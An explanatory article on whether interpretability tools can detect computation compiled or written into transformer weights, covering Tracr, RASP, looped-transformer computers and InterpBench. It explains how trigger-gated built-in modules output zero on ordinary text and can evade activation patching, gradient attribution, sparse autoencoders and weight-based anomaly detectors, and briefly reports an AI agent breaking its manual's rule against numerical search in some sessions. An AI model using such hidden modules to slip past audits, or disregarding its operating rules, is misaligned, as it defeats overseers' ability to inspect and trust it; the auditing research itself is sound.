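# How interpretability tools handle computation that was built into a model and not learned

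## What it means for a computation not to have been learned

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Interpretability researchers inspect the weights, and the intermediate values the network computes with them, to try to work out how the network produces its outputs. They developed their tools on trained networks. In training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a body of data, and nobody decides what any single weight should be.

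Weights do not have to come from training. *Don't Train It, Write It* (Rivadeneira Quintero, November 2026) describes an AI agent that enabled a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to multiply 20-digit numbers exactly. The agent added 100 attention heads and 6,252 neurons to the model and computed their weights without training. On a million tokens of unrelated text, the altered model's predictions were identical to the original's. Anyone auditing such a model will want to know whether the usual interpretability tools could find the addition, and how much it would mean if they found nothing.

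### The parts of a network

The smallest possible network multiplies its input by a single weight w. It can be trained on one example, with input 2 and desired output 6. Training starts from an arbitrary value, say w = 1, computes the squared error (2w − 6)², and moves w in the direction that lowers it. With a step size of 0.1, w goes from 1 to 2.6, then to 2.92, then to 2.984, approaching 3. This procedure is called gradient descent, and training a language model applies it to billions of weights at once. A person who knows that the task is to triple the input can set w = 3 without any training.

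Language models are transformers, which pass a text through a stack of layers as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token position, the model keeps one vector, a list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads that vector and adds its own output to it. *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) uses Qwen3.5-0.8B as its example, and in that model the vector has 1,024 entries.

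There are two kinds of layer. An attention head moves information between positions: for each token, it computes proportions over the tokens so far and mixes their information accordingly. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time. It passes the vector through a row of neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example that uses both, a model that computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. On the input "xacx", an MLP layer marks each x with 1 and every other token with 0, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1. An attention head then averages the marks up to each position, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

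A feature is a property that the network represents internally, such as "this token is an x". *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) defines features as the units of representation that do not break down into simpler independent factors. Many neurons respond to several unrelated features, such as cats and cars. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than the space has dimensions by using overlapping directions. For example, three features fit into a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When only the first is active, reading off the three directions gives 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and a ReLU sets the two negative values to zero. When the first and second are active together, the same readout gives 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so both come out at half strength. The arrangement is therefore useful only if features are rarely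 active together.

### Learned and built components

A component of a network is learned if an optimiser found its weights by fitting data, normally through gradient descent. It is built if a person, a compiler, a formula or a language model set its weights without training. A network with both kinds of component, like the multiplying Qwen, is a mixed model.

Built components arise in four ways:

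- A compiler translates a program into weights, as Lindner and colleagues' Tracr does for transformers.
- A formula computes new weights for a trained model so that it gives a different answer to a factual question, as in the editing methods of Meng and colleagues that *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) lists among its forerunners.
- A language model sets the numbers directly, a practice that Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, demonstrated on small game-playing networks and named weight-space programming.
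- A program fills lookup tables with statistics counted from text, and the tables stay fixed while a network trains around them; Kim, in *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write*, produced 97 per cent of a language model's stored weights this way.

*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) traces the idea of building computation into a network back to the 1990s. Towell and Shavlik used sets of logical rules to determine a network's layout and starting weights, and Omlin and Giles programmed finite-state machines into recurrent networks.

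The definitions concern only how a component came about, so a learned component and one that was built in could be otherwise identical. Lindner and colleagues remark that the weights in their compiled examples "could, in principle, be learned". In practice, training seldom produces the solution a designer would choose. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a small transformer that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. A person would add and carry, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect.

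Lehmann had language models design small networks for grid games and fill in every weight, without fitting or search. Networks by the four strongest models solved 68 to 90 per cent of the test episodes. When he trained the best model's designs from scratch, they solved 1 per cent within his training budget. The written networks also looked unlike anything that training produces, with 93 per cent of their parameters exactly zero and 90 per cent of the rest small integers or powers of two. The language models had read the games' source code, while the training runs had only sample levels. This difference in information explains part of the difference in success, but not the zeros and round numbers.

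### Borderline cases

Suppose someone editing a trained model wants one layer to return a certain output v whenever it receives a certain input k, and collects many such pairs from the model's activations. Least squares picks the weight matrix W that minimises the sum of ‖Wk − v‖² over the pairs, and a formula computes W in one step, without gradient descent. But the data and the objective determine every entry of W, and gradient descent on the same objective would approach the same matrix when the solution is unique, so it is unclear whether W counts as learned. The same ambiguity applies to a table of how frequently one word follows another in a text, because the observed frequencies are also the estimates that make the text most probable.

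A computation can sensibly be called built if a person chose its mechanism. In a least-squares edit, the editor chooses which layer to change, what its inputs will stand for and what it should return, and the data only supply the values. In ordinary training, the optimiser determines both the mechanism and the values. A least-squares edit is therefore a built component, though its entries will look nothing like the round numbers in Lehmann's networks, and a tool that classifies components by the appearance of their weights may well class it as learned.

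Rivadeneira Quintero set a stricter rule, which the agent sometimes broke. The agent's manual forbade gradients and numerical optimisers on the weights, such as least squares on task data, but allowed averages over classes of activations, linear discriminants and any calculation that served the design. An audit traced every weight from 55 sessions back to the code that had computed it. In 21 of them the agent had set some constants by a small numerical search, and in 13 it had used a form of gradient ascent, against the letter of the rule. None of the searches used the answers to task examples. The paper's final description of its method is therefore narrower than the rule: the agent did not backpropagate through the network or fit any weight to the answers.

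Weights written by a language model can also be the result of a search. In Takehi and colleagues' best-known edit, a language model changed the weights of a small Qwen model to stop it from repeating itself endlessly. Barry examined how the language model found the edit and concluded that most of the work, about eight hours of it, amounted to solving a linear program (optimising a linear objective under linear constraints) by trial and error. A solver did the same job in a couple of runs of about a minute each and changed an eighth as many weights. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that an edit that raises a benchmark score may owe more to search than to understanding. The edit is still built under the definition above, because no training run set the weights, but a computation can be built without anyone having had a program in mind.

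Training a compiled model afterwards also blurs the line between built and learned computation. Lindner and colleagues compressed their models by placing a single matrix between the layers and the residual stream. They trained only this matrix, with a penalty for departing from the original computation, so the compressed model runs a built program in learned coordinates. Whether the program survives when every weight is trained has to be tested. In Lehmann's fixed architecture, a single update by PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, removed most of the written networks' success, and so did a random change of the same size.

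### How origin can affect a tool's answer

Four families of tools are relevant here. A probe is a small classifier or regression that an analyst trains to predict a chosen quantity from a network's activations, the intermediate values the network computes on an input. Circuit discovery identifies the heads, layers and connections that a network uses for a given task. It usually relies on activation patching (replacing an activation with its value from another input and measuring the change in the output) or on attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the same effect faster. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that reconstructs activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Analysts hope that these directions correspond to features. Weight-based anomaly detection computes statistics from the weights alone, such as norms or the share of exact zeros,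 and flags those that differ from a reference population.

None of these tools takes the history of the weights as an input, so two networks with identical weights get the same analysis regardless of where the weights came from. A computation's origin can therefore matter only indirectly, through what a tool searches for, what its makers calibrated it on, or what an analyst infers from its output.

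SAEs are the clearest case of a built-in search target. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that anyone who uses one has already adopted the theory that features are sparse (seldom active) and linear (each one a direction). Sharkey and colleagues treat both assumptions as unsettled even for trained networks. A designer has no reason to make features sparse or linear. The compiled model that tracks the letter x is about as simple as compiled models get, yet two of the 14 dimensions in its residual stream are not sparse in any useful sense. One always holds the value 1, as a constant for later layers to use, and the other, the running fraction, stays above zero from the first x onwards.

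Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of a patch. The gates in Rivadeneira Quintero's modules are products of ReLU functions and steps, where a step is 1 if its input is positive and 0 otherwise. If a step's input is −1 on one prompt and +1 on another, patching the second value into the first run changes the step's output from 0 to 1 and opens the gate. The gradient estimate multiplies the change in the input, 2, by the slope of the step at −1, which is 0, so it predicts no effect. Learned networks have flat stretches as well, and Sharkey and colleagues already doubt whether first-order estimates are adequate there, so the difference between learned and built-in computation is probably one of degree. Gradient descent cannot adjust weights through a function whose slope is zero, but a designer can still build with such functions.

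Calibration matters most for the tools that work on weights. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers now use large public collections of trained models as data, fitting methods that predict, for instance, a network's performance from its weights. The baseline for normal weights in such a method therefore comes from trained networks. A detector would probably flag a matrix that is 93 per cent zeros, though the flag would reflect the author's style and not what the matrix does. It might miss a dense edit with a small norm.

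An SAE can miss a built component because of the data it was trained on, not because the component was built. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which SAEs trained on general text lacked good directions for a chat model's refusals, which are learned, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text had them. If an SAE misses a built component because its training text never activated that component, it has failed for the same reason, and it would have missed a learned component with the same trigger.

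Analysts also rely on their experience of how trained networks behave, including that ability fades outside the range of the training data. Rivadeneira Quintero's comparison found this in a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that gradient descent fits. After training on multiplication problems of up to 6 digits, the adapter got at most 2.1 per cent right at the longer test lengths. The agent could run the model only on the same short problems, but the modules it wrote got 100 per cent right at those longer lengths. An auditor who found machinery for short multiplication in a written module and inferred that long multiplication was out of reach would therefore be wrong, though the same inference would be right for the adapter.

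Researchers also reason in the opposite direction, using built networks to judge whether a tool can be trusted on learned ones. Sharkey and colleagues recommend testing tools on handcrafted and compiled networks because the true mechanism is known, and they mention a circuit-discovery method that Conmy and colleagues checked this way in 2023. The results of such tests are also the main evidence on how tools handle built components, but they have to be interpreted differently for that purpose. If a tool fails and the experimenters attribute the failure to an unrealistic test model, that failure is still the relevant result for someone who has to audit a built component.

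### "Grown", not built

Interpretability researchers describe neural networks in terms that leave out built components. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write, "Neural networks aren't built; they're grown." They conclude that because nobody designed the mechanisms, researchers have to study networks by observation and conjecture, as natural scientists study the weather. Sharkey and colleagues similarly open their review by saying that the capabilities of AI systems "are not designed by humans" and that developers design only the training process.

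Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conjecture that humans can understand what matters in the algorithms that networks learn. They think the field depends on this conjecture, which is called the principle of explanatory optimism. They don't argue that it is true, only that without it the project would be hopeless, since a network might run on concepts that no human can grasp. This worry does not arise for a compiled component, because a readable program existed before the weights did. Much the same has been true of written weights so far. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, observes that in Takehi and colleagues' game experiments the language model first designed a program (compute where the ball will land, move the paddle there) and then compiled it into weights. An explanation that humans can understand therefore very likely exists for a built component, but a tool tuned on learned components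 may not return it.

Part of this framework, its definition of faithfulness, does not depend on training. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation faithful to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts match the network's activations at each layer. This definition applies unchanged to a compiled transformer, and the source program supplies the intermediate values to check against.

The assumption was also reasonable. Until recently, almost every model of practical interest was wholly trained. Lindner and colleagues concede that their compiled models are "not necessarily realistic", and as late as November 2026 Kim wrote that weight-space programming had not gone beyond small networks and sparse edits. There is also no obvious reason to put a known algorithm into weights. When Lehmann asked language models for ordinary Python programs instead of weights for a fixed network, programs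 from the four strongest models solved 97 to 100 per cent of held-out episodes, compared with 56 per cent for the best written weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also point to earlier results showing that unsupervised methods cannot separate the factors in data without some assumption about its structure, so a researcher who stops relying on the regularities of trained networks needs other assumptions to replace them.

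Built components have begun to appear inside models that people use. The multiplying Qwen is a widely available model with its original weights intact and a module added inside its layers. It currently loads through a custom model file, which an auditor should notice, but that file contains no code specific to multiplication.

Some tools appear to make no assumption about whether a computation was learned, and activation patching is the clearest example. Sharkey and colleagues illustrate it with two prompts about capital cities. The analyst takes an activation from the run on Italy, inserts it into the run on France, and checks whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. If it does, that activation carried the difference, and this follows from the network's arithmetic regardless of how its weights were produced. The same is true of ablation, which deletes an activation instead of replacing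 it. A linear probe comes close, since whether a linear function can read a quantity from the activations does not depend on the weights' origin, but a probe can succeed on information that the network never uses.

An analyst still makes assumptions when setting up an intervention, especially when choosing the inputs. In Rivadeneira Quintero's modules, a gated group of heads or neurons adds exactly zero to the residual stream unless its trigger is present. Patching the group's output between two prompts that lack the trigger therefore changes nothing, because both outputs are zero.

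## Compiling a known program into transformer weights, step by step

An analyst who knows what a component computes can choose inputs that activate it. In a compiled transformer, the analyst can know this for every component, because the program determines every weight. One model by Lindner and colleagues computes the running fraction of tokens equal to "x" and is simple enough to follow by hand from source code to output.

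### The RASP language

Tracr compiles programs written in RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed the language in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021) so that each operation corresponds to something a transformer layer can do. A program starts from two sequences, the input tokens and their positions (numbered from 0), and every operation produces another sequence of the same length.

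Element-wise operations treat each position separately. Adding 1 to the positions 0, 1, 2 gives 1, 2, 3, and comparing each token with "x" gives a sequence of true or false values. These operations correspond to MLP layers.

RASP moves information between positions with two operations, select and aggregate. Select checks a condition for every pair of positions. If the condition is "the same position or an earlier one", the first token of a three-token input selects itself, the second selects the first two, and the third selects all three. Aggregate then averages a sequence over the selected positions, which turns 10, 20, 30 into 10, 15, 20. Together, the two operations correspond to an attention head. Select determines which positions the head reads from, and aggregate determines what it retrieves from them. RASP also has an operation called selector_width, which counts how many positions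 each position selects. With the condition "same token", it turns "hello" into 1, 1, 2, 2, 1.

The language rules out programs that a transformer could not run. It has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Its select operation can compare only two positions at a time. Weiss and colleagues could therefore work out from a program how many layers and heads a task needs. Their program for checking two independent kinds of brackets needed two layers and three heads, the same as a transformer that other researchers had designed by hand.

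Weiss and colleagues still used training to get working weights. On one counting task, they trained a transformer to match both the right answers and the program's attention patterns. It reached 99.9 per cent accuracy, with attention patterns much like the program's. This is weak evidence that gradient descent would find the program without being trained on its attention patterns, though they do report that ordinary training occasionally finds the RASP solution.

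### From program to weights

Tracr calculates the model's weights instead of training them. It first turns the program into a graph, with one node for each operation and arrows showing which results each operation needs. It then lists every value that each variable could take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are fixed in advance. For inputs of up to four tokens, for example, the running fraction can only be 0, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 or 1. The method can overestimate, so a variable's list may include values that never occur.

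Tracr uses the list to store each variable in the residual stream, in one of two encodings. A categorical variable gets one direction for each possible value. The direction for the current value holds 1 and the others hold 0, which is called a one-hot encoding. A numerical variable gets a single direction, which holds the value itself. With four positions numbered from 0, position 2 is stored as 0, 0, 1, 0 in the categorical encoding and as 2 in the numerical one. The programmer marks which encoding each variable should have. Variables to be averaged should be numerical, because the average of different one-hot vectors is not one-hot. Variables that the select operation compares must be categorical.

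Tracr next translates each operation separately:

- An element-wise operation becomes an MLP block. If its input and output are categorical, the block is a lookup table. If they are numerical, the block sorts the input into narrow ranges and returns a stored output for each range.
- A select-aggregate pair becomes an attention head. A head has one matrix that gives every pair of positions a score, and another that determines which information it copies and where it writes the result. The select operation fixes the scoring matrix, and the aggregate operation fixes the copying matrix.

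Tracr then assigns the blocks to layers. Attention and MLP layers alternate, and each block must come after the blocks whose results it needs. Finding the smallest arrangement is a hard combinatorial problem, so Tracr uses rules of thumb that always give a correct layout but sometimes use more layers than necessary. Finally, it gives each variable its own part of the residual stream, at right angles to all the others, and fills in the weight matrices. The result is a standard transformer without layer normalisation, the rescaling step that most language models apply to the residual stream.

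### The running-fraction model

In RASP, the program has three lines:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The compiled model has a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, and the other two hold the variables is_x and frac_prevs. Every input must begin with a special beginning-of-sequence token, or BOS. On the input x, a, c, x, the directions end up with these values:

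| Direction | BOS | x | a | c | x | Written by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tokens:x | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | input |
| tokens:a | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | input |
| tokens:b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | input |
| tokens:c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | input |
| tokens:bos | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | input |
| indices:0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | input |
| indices:1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | input |
| indices:2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | input |
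| indices:3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | input |
| one | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | input |
| is_x | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | MLP layer |
| frac_prevs | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | attention head |

Two more input directions, which stay at 0 on this input, bring the total to 14. The model has four layers: attention, MLP, attention, MLP. The program needs an MLP layer followed by an attention layer, so the first attention layer and the last MLP layer do nothing.

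The MLP layer needs only one neuron to compute is_x. The neuron reads tokens:x, which is 1 or 0, passes it through a ReLU that leaves it unchanged, and writes it to is_x.

The attention head then does the averaging. For each pair of positions, the select operation gives 1 if the head should read from the second position and 0 if not. Tracr adds 1/2 to the score of the BOS token and multiplies everything by 100. The resulting scores are:

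| Computing the output at | BOS | x | a | c | x | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first x | 50 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a | 50 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| c | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 1/3 |
| second x | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1/2 |

The softmax function turns each row of scores into proportions by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the row's total of these results. In the row for a, the two selected tokens each get e¹⁰⁰ / (2e¹⁰⁰ + e⁵⁰ + 2), which is 1/2 to more than twenty decimal places. The BOS token gets about 10⁻²². The head then uses these proportions to take a weighted average of is_x. At a, this is half of 1 plus half of 0, or 1/2.

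The BOS token handles positions that select nothing. If the condition were "strictly earlier", the first x would have no token to read from, but softmax proportions must still add up to 1. With every other score at 0 and BOS at 50, all the attention goes to BOS, where is_x is 0, so the output is 0, as RASP prescribes. Tracr also uses BOS for counting. When Tracr gives BOS the same score as a selected token, BOS receives 1/(1 + w) of the attention, where w is the number of tokens selected. If that proportion is 1/4, a later MLP layer can compute that w is 3.

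Because selected tokens score so high, an unselected token whose score rose from 0 to 90 would still get less than a twenty-thousandth of the attention that a selected token gets. But the high scores also make the head sensitive to small errors in selected tokens' activations, because these tokens share attention equally only when their scores are exactly tied. If indices:0 held 1.01 instead of 1 at the first x, that x would score 101 in the row for a, attention would split 73 to 27 between x and a, and the model would output a running fraction of 0.73 instead of 0.5. A tool that replaces the model's activations with close approximations can therefore change the output a great deal.

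The scoring scheme also limits which programs Tracr accepts. Suppose a head should read from tokens that meet condition A or condition B. Adding the two selectors gives a score of 100 to tokens that meet one condition and 200 to tokens that meet both, so any token that meets both takes practically all the attention. Lindner and colleagues prove that, except in special cases, no single head built this way can implement "or". They later agreed on the Alignment Forum that a construction that accounts for the softmax could get around the proof, though it would conflict with their use of the BOS token. Tracr does not let programs combine select conditions, but a programmer can get the same effect by first storing every pair of values as a separate variable, which takes many more dimensions.

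### What is distinctive about the weights

Each variable in a Tracr model has its own directions, which nothing else uses in any layer, so there is no superposition. In the running-fraction model, an analyst can read is_x off a single coordinate without any tool.

Attention in compiled models is close to all-or-nothing because the attention scores of selected and unselected tokens differ by at least 50. Compiled models also fall back on the BOS token, as trained transformers sometimes do.

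The model also has no backup components. One neuron can compute is_x, and only one head computes the fraction, so deleting either sets the output to 0 everywhere. The model does store some information twice. After the MLP layer, tokens:x and is_x contain the same values at every position, and both show exactly which tokens are x. But the attention head copies only is_x, so changing tokens:x at that point has no effect on the output.

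Most weights are zero. The matrix that determines what the head copies has 14 × 14 = 196 entries, and the only nonzero one maps is_x to frac_prevs. The zeros depend on the choice of coordinates. Lindner and colleagues, who regard such tidy models as unrealistic, point out that one could rotate the residual stream. Rotating it consistently across all layers would remove most of the zeros without changing the outputs, but the variables would still be at right angles to each other.

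### Squeezing the program into fewer dimensions

Lindner and colleagues also tested what happens when a compiled program must fit into fewer dimensions, by training the compression matrix described earlier. They gave equal weight to matching the original model's outputs and matching the result of every layer.

The running-fraction model could be compressed from 14 dimensions to 6 with practically no loss of accuracy, but accuracy fell with fewer than 6. With 8 dimensions, the three variables that matter most (tokens:x, is_x and frac_prevs) mostly had dimensions of their own. The directions for a, b and c disappeared, since the program only checks whether a token is x. The position directions overlapped. They are a good candidate for superposition because only one of them is active at any position. The directions for tokens:x and is_x also partly overlapped, which Lindner and colleagues attribute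 to the two variables carrying nearly the same information.

For comparison, they also compressed the model with principal component analysis, a standard method that keeps the directions along which the activations vary most. Unlike the trained matrix, this method did not separate the useful variables from the useless ones, because the tokens a, b and c vary from one input to the next just as x does, even though the program ignores the differences between them.

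Compression changed how a second program was carried out. This program sorts a list of distinct numbers by counting how many others are smaller than each number, then moving the number to that position. For the list 3, 1, 2, the counts are 2, 0, 1. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original model's, where 1 would mean that they pointed in the same direction. Lindner and colleagues examined individual layers and traced the difference to the variable for the target position. The compiler had stored it as a one-hot vector, while the compressed model seemed to use a single number.

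Training had changed how the model stored a variable, even though it could adjust only one matrix and the objective penalised any departure from the original layers. The source code therefore no longer describes the compressed model exactly, and the model's near-perfect accuracy does not reveal the change. Someone who scored an interpretability tool against the original program might mark the tool wrong for correctly reporting the new encoding.

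### Loops and general-purpose computers

RASP programs run for a fixed number of steps. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a language and compiler that add loops. ALTA can compile to a Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly, and it represents what an MLP layer does as a sparse set of rules instead of a full table of inputs. With a loop, a program can compute parity (whether the number of 1s in a string of bits is odd) by going through the bits one at a time and flipping a stored answer at every 1. Shaw and colleagues wrote programs for parity and addition that work at any length, and a program that solves SCAN, a benchmark that tests whether a system can handle new combinations of familiar commands. None of these programs needs to write out intermediate steps as text.

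In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) set the weights of a transformer so that it acts as a simple computer and can run arbitrary programs when its output is repeatedly fed back as input. The input sequence contains both the instructions and the memory. In one version, the computer has a single instruction, which is enough to express any computation. It subtracts one number from another and jumps to a different place in the program if the result is zero or less.

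*Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) reports that this one-instruction machine took 10 layers, and presents a computer with 22 instructions that takes 8. The computer has about 4.7 million parameters, 99.9 per cent of them zero, and executes one instruction per pass through its layers. It needs so few layers because all 22 instructions share a single subtraction. To add two numbers, it subtracts the negative of one from the other, and to copy a number, it subtracts zero. A compiler translates a subset of C into these instructions. Turkcan used it to compile a 284-instruction Sudoku solver and a playable Snake game. The model passed all 111 tests of its instructions and compiled programs.

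Loom makes yes-or-no decisions with pairs of ReLU neurons. For a whole number t, ReLU(t + 1) − ReLU(t) is 1 if t is zero or more and 0 otherwise. For example, t = 3 gives 4 − 3 = 1, and t = −2 gives 0 − 0 = 0. Loom stores every bit as −1 or +1, and its last layer uses the same kind of arithmetic to round values that have drifted by up to 0.1 back to exactly −1 or +1. This removes small disturbances that would spread through the running-fraction model. If an analyst changes one of those bits slightly and sees no effect, the bit may still be important.

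Loom also differs from Tracr in where the program is stored. Tracr compiles the running-fraction program into the weights, while Loom's weights contain only the computer, which receives the Sudoku solver as input. Someone who fully understood Loom's weights would know which instructions it can execute but not what it was being used for.

### Percepta's interpreter

In March 2026 the applied AI company Percepta presented a transformer that executes programs as it generates text. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes it as an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level instruction set to which C programs can be compiled. The model receives the program as part of its input, then writes out a record of the program's execution, using at most five tokens per instruction. To add 3 and 5, it writes 3, then 5, then 8, and then outputs 8.

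The model is small, with 7 layers, a 36-dimensional residual stream and 18 two-dimensional attention heads per layer. The published code implies about 63,500 weights, not counting the tables that translate between tokens and vectors. The model generates more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor, which at five tokens per instruction is at least 6,000 instructions per second. According to Tzamos, it solved a famously hard Sudoku in under three minutes.

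The model is fast because its attention heads are two-dimensional. It uses attention to look up what the program last stored at a given memory address. The key for address j is the vector (2j, −j²), and a lookup of address i uses the query (i, 1). (The post omits the minus sign from the key, but the method does not work without it.) The score is 2ij − j², which is highest when j equals i. For a lookup of address 3, the keys for addresses 2, 3 and 4 score 8, 9 and 8. An ordinary attention head would compare the query with every earlier token. In two dimensions, the keys are points in a plane and the best match lies on their outer boundary, where the number of search steps grows only with the logarithm of the number of tokens. A search over a million tokens takes about 20 steps instead of a million comparisons.

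Secondary accounts disagree about where the weights came from. Maxim AI's *Computation Beyond Tool Use* reports that Percepta trained the model, while @austegard.com, in *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, describes an interpreter compiled into the weights. The original post supports both readings. Tzamos writes that "the model learns an interpreter", but the next sentence mentions "the compilation machinery we built for generating those weights".

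The weights were very probably compiled. The post describes no training data, training objective or training run, and it gives explicit formulas for what the attention heads compute. It also says that the transformer will execute any correct program correctly, which would be hard to guarantee for weights fitted to examples. Percepta's *Field Notes* (2026) summarises the work as "We build a computer inside a transformer". The word "compiled" may cause some of the confusion, because the post also uses it for the Sudoku solver, which was compiled into WebAssembly that the model reads as tokens. Tzamos presents compiling arbitrary programs directly into the weights as a possible next step.

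### Compiled parts inside language models

Percepta's interpreter is a standalone model, but developers have since put processors into existing language models. *LM2* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) describes Qwenputer, a 32-bit processor compiled into extra layers of Qwen3.5-4B, and QwenPU, an extended version that can run a small story-writing language model as an ordinary program. Running the story model this way is slow because the large model has to process about 53,000 tokens for each token of the story.

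Chawla and Dhiman compiled a story-writing network directly into the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, without the processor. They first trained the network with neurons that could only be on or off and sums that had to stay within a narrow range of whole numbers. These constraints were necessary because Qwen's number format represents every whole number exactly only up to 256. A compiler then turned the trained network into 40 layers, which come before Qwen's own 24. The combined model produces one character of a story per token, but it predicts new text less accurately than the network that QwenPU runs, at 1.145 bits per character compared with 0.894.

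This component is partly learned and partly built. Gradient descent found the 5.7 million nonzero weights of the story network, and a compiler transferred them to the larger model. Chawla and Dhiman designed the rest, including a memory that records which character last followed a given string and a circuit that picks the highest-scoring character by comparing all 64 candidates in pairs. On ordinary text, every part of the compiled circuit outputs exactly zero.

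The component also departs from Tracr's practice of giving each variable a place in the residual stream. The story network has 6,400 hidden neurons, and storing all their outputs there would have made the model much larger. Chawla and Dhiman therefore let each neuron contribute directly to the sums that the next layer needs. Individual neuron values exist only inside the MLP layers, so an analyst who examined only the residual stream would see just the sums.

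## Choosing a test model: compiled, retrained or mixed

To find out whether a tool detects a built component, a tester needs a model that contains one and a record of where it is and what it does. A compiled transformer comes with this record. A tester can also train a network to follow a known program, or place a compiled part inside a language model. The choice depends on whether the tester wants to know how good the tool is in general or how it handles built components.

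### Ready-made compiled models

RASP is slow to write, because programmers have to rethink even familiar algorithms in terms of select and aggregate. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024), in *TracrBench*, therefore collected 121 programs together with their compiled weights. They chose short tasks, such as replacing each number in a list with the count of larger numbers, and asked GPT-4 to write the programs. It got 49 right, and they wrote the other 72 by hand. They accepted a generated program only if it passed five checks:

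1. The program runs without errors.
2. Its outputs match those of an ordinary Python function on 1,000 random inputs of up to ten elements.
3. It passes Tracr's own validator, which catches some programs that would not convert into equivalent weights.
4. Tracr turns it into weights without errors.
5. The resulting transformer gives the right outputs on the same 1,000 inputs.

Anyone who adds programs to the collection should repeat the last check, since a correct program can still yield an incorrect network.

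Most of the programs are short, with about six RASP operations. The longest has 43, and the largest compiled model has 2.7 million parameters. Many of the programs are also poor tests of circuit-finding tools. Of the 59 that other researchers later reused, well over half process each element separately, for example by cubing it or taking its sine. These programs need no attention heads, so the circuit may be a single MLP layer. Programs that chain several operations across positions make better tests.

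Thurnherr and Scheurer recommend the collection for testing tools but not for developing them. Compiled weights are simpler than trained ones, so a method that succeeds on them may still fail on a trained network. They add that a method that can interpret trained transformers should also work on compiled ones. Anyone auditing built components needs to test that second claim. There is already reason to doubt it, because attribution patching can miss the step-function gates in Rivadeneira Quintero's modules.

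### Training a network to follow a program

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) argue that compiled models are too unlike trained ones to be useful test subjects. They cite the zeros in the weights, the lack of superposition, and the small part of the activations that compiled models use for the task. Researchers who tuned a tool on such models would fit it to the wrong kind of network. Lindner and colleagues' compression does not solve the problem, because components that are entirely zero stay zero.

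Gupta and colleagues trained 86 transformers to carry out known mechanisms. The mechanism is a compiled program for 85 of them and, for the other, a simplified version of a circuit that other researchers had found in GPT-2. GPT-2 uses that circuit to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary".

The training method, strict interchange intervention training, uses activation patching as a source of training targets. The running-fraction program shows how it works:

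1. Pair the components. The compiled MLP layer that computes is_x gets a partner MLP layer in the new network, and the averaging head gets a randomly chosen head in the matching layer. The new network's remaining components stay unpaired.
2. Pick two inputs, such as a, a, c and x, a, c. The correct outputs for the first are 0, 0, 0.
3. Run the compiled model on the first input, but replace the MLP layer's output with its output on the second. The variable is_x now holds 1, 0, 0, so the head returns 1, 1/2, 1/3.
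4. Make the same replacement in the new network, and adjust its weights to bring its output closer to 1, 1/2, 1/3.
5. Replace the output of an unpaired component in the same way, and adjust the weights to keep the network's output at 0, 0, 0.
6. Run the new network on the first input without any replacement, and adjust the weights towards 0, 0, 0.

Training repeats these steps with other inputs and components. Step 5 makes the method stricter than an earlier version by Geiger and colleagues, which left it out. Suppose a network has three components, and one should compute 3x + 2 while the other two stay idle. If those two output x and −x, they cancel, so the network gives correct answers and passes every test in step 4. But replacing the output of either one alone changes the answer, which step 5 penalises.

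For the main 16 models, training continued until every replacement gave the right result on the validation data, which usually took between one and eight hours on a single GPU. For 69 models added later, Gupta and colleagues combined the three adjustments into one and replaced about half of the unpaired components at a time. This makes the network less likely to keep backup components that take over when another fails.

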